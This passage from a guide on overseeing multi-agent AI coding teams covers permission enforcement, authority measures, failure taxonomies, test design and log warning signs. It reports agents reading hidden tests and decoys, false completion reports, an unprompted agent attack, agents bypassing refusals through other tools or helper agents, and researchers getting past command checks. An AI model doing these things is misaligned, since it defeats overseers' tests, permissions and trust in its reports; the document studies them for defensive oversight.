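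These limits would be harder to accept in a war, where units may lose contact with one another and with headquarters, and people can die because of a delay. A company's agents are more likely to find that the lead is asleep while the table program still works normally. When she returns, they should report any loans or changes of order so she can confirm or reverse them.

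## Enforcing and testing the arrangement

When the lead is asleep or on a flight, nobody checks whether her agents follow the priority table. She can leave some rules as text in their prompts, but software has to enforce any rule that would cause lasting damage if an agent broke it. She also has to test whether her agents work better with the arrangement than without it.

### Rules in prompts and rules in permissions

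Permissions can block an action that an agent attempts despite a rule in its prompt. For example, if the prompt tells the security agent not to edit the schema file, the agent will usually obey, but it might lose track of the rule during a long task or decide that an urgent flaw justifies an exception. If its account lacks write access to the file, the edit will still fail.

Small error rates add up when agents act often. If its actions are independent, an agent that follows a rule 99% of the time has about a 95% chance of breaking it at least once in 300 actions (1 − 0.99^300). Models may follow rules less reliably than this when instructions conflict, since even the best model in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark of ranked instructions passed fewer than half of the tasks.

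Giving an agent a title in its prompt may change very little. *When Agents Coordinate* (Destefanis and Aste, 2026) reports on 1,902 runs in which up to 16 agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote small Python programs. In some teams, one agent's prompt named it the coordinator. The other agents didn't start routing messages through it, and these teams were not reliably more successful. However, the other agents' prompts didn't mention the coordinator. A priority table that every agent reads should have more effect, though agents can still fail to follow it.

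Attackers are another reason to enforce rules outside the model. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, point out that many defences use a second model to spot malicious instructions, which attackers can also fool. Their system labels each agent and tool, then checks every action against fixed policies. It also traces requests from one agent to the next, which guards against the confused deputy problem.

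The system blocked every attack in Ji and colleagues' tests. But they assume that agents exceed their permissions only when an attacker prompts them to, and no attacker prompted the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. A fixed policy can still help in such cases, because it applies regardless of why an agent acts.

Permissions can only prevent actions. They can stop the test agent from using a fifth machine, but they can't make it suggest a better test or question a false claim. The lead has to write those duties down and check the results.

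### Where each rule belongs

The lead can write some of her rules as text, enforce others through permissions or a scheduler (the program that allocates machines, locks and time slots), and enforce the rest herself.

| Where | Rules in the running example | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Offer the security agent every useful test. Query false facts. Act on the lead's intent when the plan no longer fits. | These rules need judgment. |
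| Permissions | Only the database agent may change the schema file. No agent may delete a backup. An agent that has lost priority can't save changes under its old term. | A program can recognise a breach, and the damage may be lasting. |
| Scheduler | The patch gets four test machines. The migration keeps at least two. Locks and directives expire on time. | These rules only need counting and a clock. |
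| The lead | Split the live users table. Widen an agent's mandate. Renew the patch's priority after Wednesday. | The step is irreversible or changes who has authority. |

Some rules need to be enforced in more than one way. The rule "Test the patch before installing it" should be in the agents' prompts so that they plan for testing, but the installation tool should also reject any version without a complete test record. If attackers are already using the flaw that the patch fixes, only the lead should be able to override the tool.

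Permissions also have to change when priorities do. Only the security agent may edit the login code until the patch is live, and then the release agent needs access again. If the lead changes access rights by hand, they will soon be out of date, so the table program should update them whenever a task starts, ends or passes to another agent.

A restriction works only if it covers every route to the same result. For example, if the lead disables the security agent's file-editing tool, the agent may still be able to change the schema file by running an operating system command or starting a helper agent that has the tool.

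### How AuthorityLens measures authority

Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *AuthorityLens*, measure authority by what participants can bring about, whatever their titles and settings. They list outcomes that matter, such as deleting a file outside the project, and work out which groups of people and agents could achieve each one. They count only groups in which every member is necessary. From these groups they calculate three measures:

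- System authority is the share of the listed outcomes that at least one group can achieve.
- Authority separation is the average size of the smallest group, across the outcomes that are possible.
- Principal authority is one participant's score. It gets 1 for an outcome it can achieve alone, 1/2 if it needs one other participant, 1/3 if it needs two, and 0 if it can't contribute. The score is the average over all the listed outcomes.

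For the four software agents, a very short list might look like this. The lead can approve actions but can't carry them out herself.

| Outcome | Who must take part |
|---|---|
| Change the schema file | Database agent |
| Install a version on the live servers | Release agent and lead |
| Split the live users table | Database agent and lead |
| Delete a backup | Nobody can do this |

Three of the four outcomes are possible, so system authority is 0.75. Authority separation is (1 + 2 + 2)/3, or about 1.67. The database agent's score is (1 + 0 + 1/2 + 0)/4 = 0.375.

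If the lead starts a second copy of the database agent with the same permissions, the copy also scores 0.375 and the other numbers stay the same. Chen and colleagues call this replicating authority. It adds an agent but no check on the work. Alternatively, she could separate authority by requiring the test agent to confirm that the backup can be restored before anyone splits the table. This adds a check, and that outcome would then need three participants, so authority separation would rise to 2 and the database agent's score would fall to 0.33.

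### What current coding agents can do

Chen and colleagues applied these measures to 13 configurations of three coding agents: OpenAI's Codex, OpenCode and Google's Gemini CLI. Their list had 599 outcomes. The table shows some of the results.

| Configuration | Possible outcomes | Authority separation |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, user approves risky actions | 597 | 1.47 |
| Codex, full access | 599 | 1.00 |
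| OpenCode, build mode | 537 | 1.00 |
| OpenCode, plan mode | 537 | 1.00 |
| Gemini, default | 552 | 1.86 |
| Gemini, default with a reviewing model | 552 | 2.84 |

Full access in Codex made only two more outcomes possible. Its main effect was to remove the need for a second participant in 279 outcomes, so the agent could achieve everything on the list alone.

OpenCode's plan mode restricts the main agent's file-editing tool, but the agent can still run commands and delegate to other agents, so it could achieve the same outcomes as in build mode. Gemini's plan mode removes the ability to run commands, which cut the number of possible outcomes from 552 to 76.

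Helper agents often had the same authority as the main agent. OpenCode's Explore helper is meant to look through code, but it could achieve all 537 outcomes by itself. A lead who starts such a helper for a read-only job should check its permissions, because its name and role description don't limit what it can do.

Chen and colleagues also got past some of the checks that Codex and OpenCode apply to individual commands. Codex's sandbox, which limits what any command can reach, still protected files outside the project. OpenCode had no such limit, so its agent could delete outside files without approval. The researchers reported these problems privately to both projects. This gives the lead a reason to restrict what each agent's account can reach rather than rely on a program that inspects the agent's commands.

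The measures show which outcomes are possible, but not how likely or harmful they are. They weight every outcome equally and count a careless reviewer as much as a careful one. Adding a reviewing model to Gemini raised the separation score by almost a full participant, but a reviewer that runs on the same model as the agent may miss the same errors. The researchers may also have missed routes, in which case the agents have more authority than they measured.

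### How teams of agents usually fail

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduced a widely used classification of failures called MAST. Experts developed the categories by studying 150 records of agents at work, and refined the definitions until they largely agreed on how to apply them. A language model then used the categories to label a larger set of 1,642 records from seven systems.

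MAST groups 14 types of failure into three categories. Its percentages are shares of the failures found, so they don't show how often a run fails.

| Category | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating steps (15.7%), not knowing when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task specification (11.8%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%), ignoring another agent's input (1.9%) |
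| Verification | 23.5% | Checking wrongly (9.1%), checking too little or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

A priority rule could directly prevent only a few of these failures. It might stop agents from ignoring the prioritised agent's input or, if it specified who may declare a task finished, from stopping too early. These two problems account for about 8% of the failures. The duties to query unclear instructions and check work relate to about 24%, so they may matter more than the ranking.

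Cemri and colleagues tried a rule of this kind in ChatDev, a system whose agents play the staff of a software company. They changed the role prompts so that only the superior agent could end a conversation, and the success rate on a set of programming tasks rose by 9.4 percentage points. The revised prompts also clarified the roles in other ways, so the rule may not account for the whole increase.

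MAST probably understates the value of priority rules for overlapping mandates, because none of its 14 failure types is a clash between two agents with legitimate claims on the same file or machine.

Later research supports its emphasis on verification. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to a system that investigates faults and found that verification failures were strongly associated with failed runs. However, the paper's overall frequencies repeat those of Cemri and colleagues, so they are not independent confirmation.

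Other papers describe what MAST leaves out. According to *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a designer can't tell from a system's architecture alone which of the 14 failures it will have. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) notes that methods for diagnosing failures mostly rely on records of what agents did, without explicitly considering who could communicate with whom. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) offers a separate classification of communication failures, in which one failure can have several labels because causes often interact.

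Failures can also be hard to notice. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that failed runs often finish without any error message, and that language models used as judges give conflicting causes for the failures. The lead should base her main measures on tests and logs, and use a model's diagnosis only to decide what to examine.

### Failures that appear only in combination

Testing each agent separately will miss some failures, because an agent in a team works from text that other agents have just written, which no tester could have supplied in advance. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices and concluded that agents weaken a basic assumption behind them: that tests of the parts indicate how the whole will behave.

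In a planning system, one agent might plan supplies, another strikes and a third intelligence collection. Each plan is sound, but the three may assume that friendly forces are in different places at different times. The defect appears only when someone combines the plans.

Richard and colleagues infer these problems from the properties of agents and don't demonstrate them in operational tests. Destefanis and Aste, however, observed a similar failure in software. Eight agents each wrote one step of an invoice calculation. All ten runs failed because the agents never agreed whether to round at every step or once at the end, though they discussed it in every run. The question involved two agents' steps, and neither agent was responsible for deciding it. The lead's priority table wouldn't have settled it unless the table also named someone to decide questions that involve more than one agent's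 work.

In another of Richard and colleagues' scenarios, a system reorders priorities as a battle develops. It may be responding to new intelligence or misreading the commander's intent, and the new order of tasks can look the same either way. Similarly, if the test agent starts helping the migration before the release, the lead can't tell from the result alone whether the change was justified. She should require agents to cite the fact or instruction behind every reordering.

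### A test plan for the priority rule

The lead can test her arrangement by running the same tasks under four conditions.

| Condition | What it is for |
|---|---|
| A single agent does all the work | Shows whether a team is worth having |
| A team without the priority rule | Shows how well the agents coordinate by themselves |
| A team with the priority rule | Shows what the rule adds |
| A team with the rule and a planted error in the prioritised agent's plan | Shows whether supporting agents challenge mistakes |

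The model, tools and total computing budget should be the same throughout.

Richard and colleagues suggest planting errors by altering a correct message from an earlier run or by replaying a real failure. The error might be a line in the security agent's plan saying that last night's backup worked, when the backup log shows that it failed. The database agent must have access to the log, because otherwise it could catch the error only by luck. The lead should also plant some of the same errors in the team without the rule, to see whether the rule makes the database agent less likely to object.

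She also needs tasks that produce conflicts. In some of Destefanis and Aste's runs, two agents received versions of a specification that differed on whether an order for zero items was valid. Neither agent was told which version the final tests would enforce.

The lead can then record these measures.

| Measure | How to count it |
|---|---|
| Task success | Share of runs that pass every final test |
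| Conflicts per run | Times two agents claim or change the same thing in incompatible ways |
| Time to resolution | Time from the first sign of a conflict to a decision, with unresolved conflicts listed separately |
| Justified challenges | Share of planted errors that a supporting agent queries, escalates or refuses before the step goes ahead |
| Unjustified challenges | Share of sound plans that a supporting agent holds up |
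| Cost | Tokens, machine-hours and the lead's own time |

She shouldn't judge the agents by the share of their challenges that are correct, because that share depends on how many errors she plants. In the earlier example, where 5% of plans contained an error, only about 30% of the alarms were correct. If half of the test plans were faulty, 89% of the alarms from the same checks would be correct.

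The final tests have to be kept where the agents can't access them. Destefanis and Aste did not prompt their agents to look for the hidden tests, but a check found that agents had read them, along with the model solution. The researchers then ran another 244 teams with decoy files in place of the real ones, and agents tried to access the hidden material in about four fifths of those runs.

### How many runs the test needs

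Suppose the team succeeds 80% of the time without the priority rule, and the lead wants to detect a fall to 70% with it. She accepts a 5% risk of seeing a difference where none exists, and wants an 80% chance (called the power of the test) of detecting the fall if it is real. The number of runs she needs in each condition is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3) / (0.8 − 0.7)² = 7.84 × 0.37 / 0.01 ≈ 290.

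The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Four conditions would take 1,160 runs in total. With only 50 runs per condition, she would detect the fall about one time in five. Detecting a fall from 80% to 75% would take about 1,090 runs per condition.

Running the same tasks under both conditions can reduce these numbers, because some tasks are easy or hard for any team. If the two teams' results differ on only 20% of tasks, about 155 tasks are enough to detect the same ten-point fall. The tasks should also vary, because the lead would learn very little about other work if all 290 runs used the same patch.

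Before trusting any difference between arrangements, she should compare two identical ones. In *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?*, Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026) made a similar comparison of three versions of a customer service system while their coordination features were inactive, so all three should have performed about equally. In one round of 100 tasks, one version beat another by 18 points, a statistically significant difference, but in a second round it lost by three points.

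Kaliyev and Maryanskyy examined ten recent coordination designs, and seven had reported gains smaller than this noise. They measured the noise on one benchmark and mainly one model, so those gains may still be real, but the lead should repeat a promising result before she relies on it.

She may learn more quickly from the other measures. If the rule cuts conflicts from six per run to two, a few dozen runs will probably show it. But the agents might reduce conflicts by avoiding difficult work, so she still has to measure task success.

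### Warning signs in the logs

The lead should log every message, file access, refused action and machine allocation, with the time and the agent responsible. Destefanis and Aste record files as well as messages because agents also coordinate through the files they read and write. Their system missed files that agents opened with operating system commands, so the lead should log access at the file level.

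| Sign in the logs | What may be wrong |
|---|---|
| Agents keep discussing a question without reaching a decision | Nobody owns the question |
| An agent reports finished work, but the logs contain no matching edit or test run | The report is false, as some were in CooperBench |
| Supporting agents never challenge a plan, even one with a planted error | They defer too much |
| The repository often rejects changes based on old versions or terms | Agents are working from outdated plans |
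| The lowest-ranked task makes no progress for days | Other tasks are taking all its resources |
| After a refusal, an agent gets the same result with another tool or through another agent | A permission doesn't cover every route |
| The order of work changes without a new fact or instruction | An agent has misread the lead's intent |
| Agents with no part of the task send most of the messages | The team is too large |

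The last sign appeared in Destefanis and Aste's teams of eight, where only four agents held part of the specification. The other four sent 62% of the messages because they had to ask for all of it.

The lead should watch her own behaviour too. If she approves almost every request, the agents may have become very reliable or she may have stopped reading carefully. Richard and colleagues recommend recording each rejection and the reason for it. She could also slip an occasional bad request into her own queue.

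Finally, she has to repeat the tests when the system changes. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) recommends retesting any agent that has received a software update, since a new model version can change how the whole team behaves. Richard and colleagues add that an agent with a lasting memory can change without an update. They suggest keeping a frozen copy of the system that passed its tests and comparing its behaviour with the live system's on a sample of real work.

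Planting a small set of errors is a useful regular check. If supporting agents normally catch 80% of planted errors, the chance that they catch three or fewer out of ten is below 0.1%, so a result that low would justify suspending the arrangement until the lead finds the cause.
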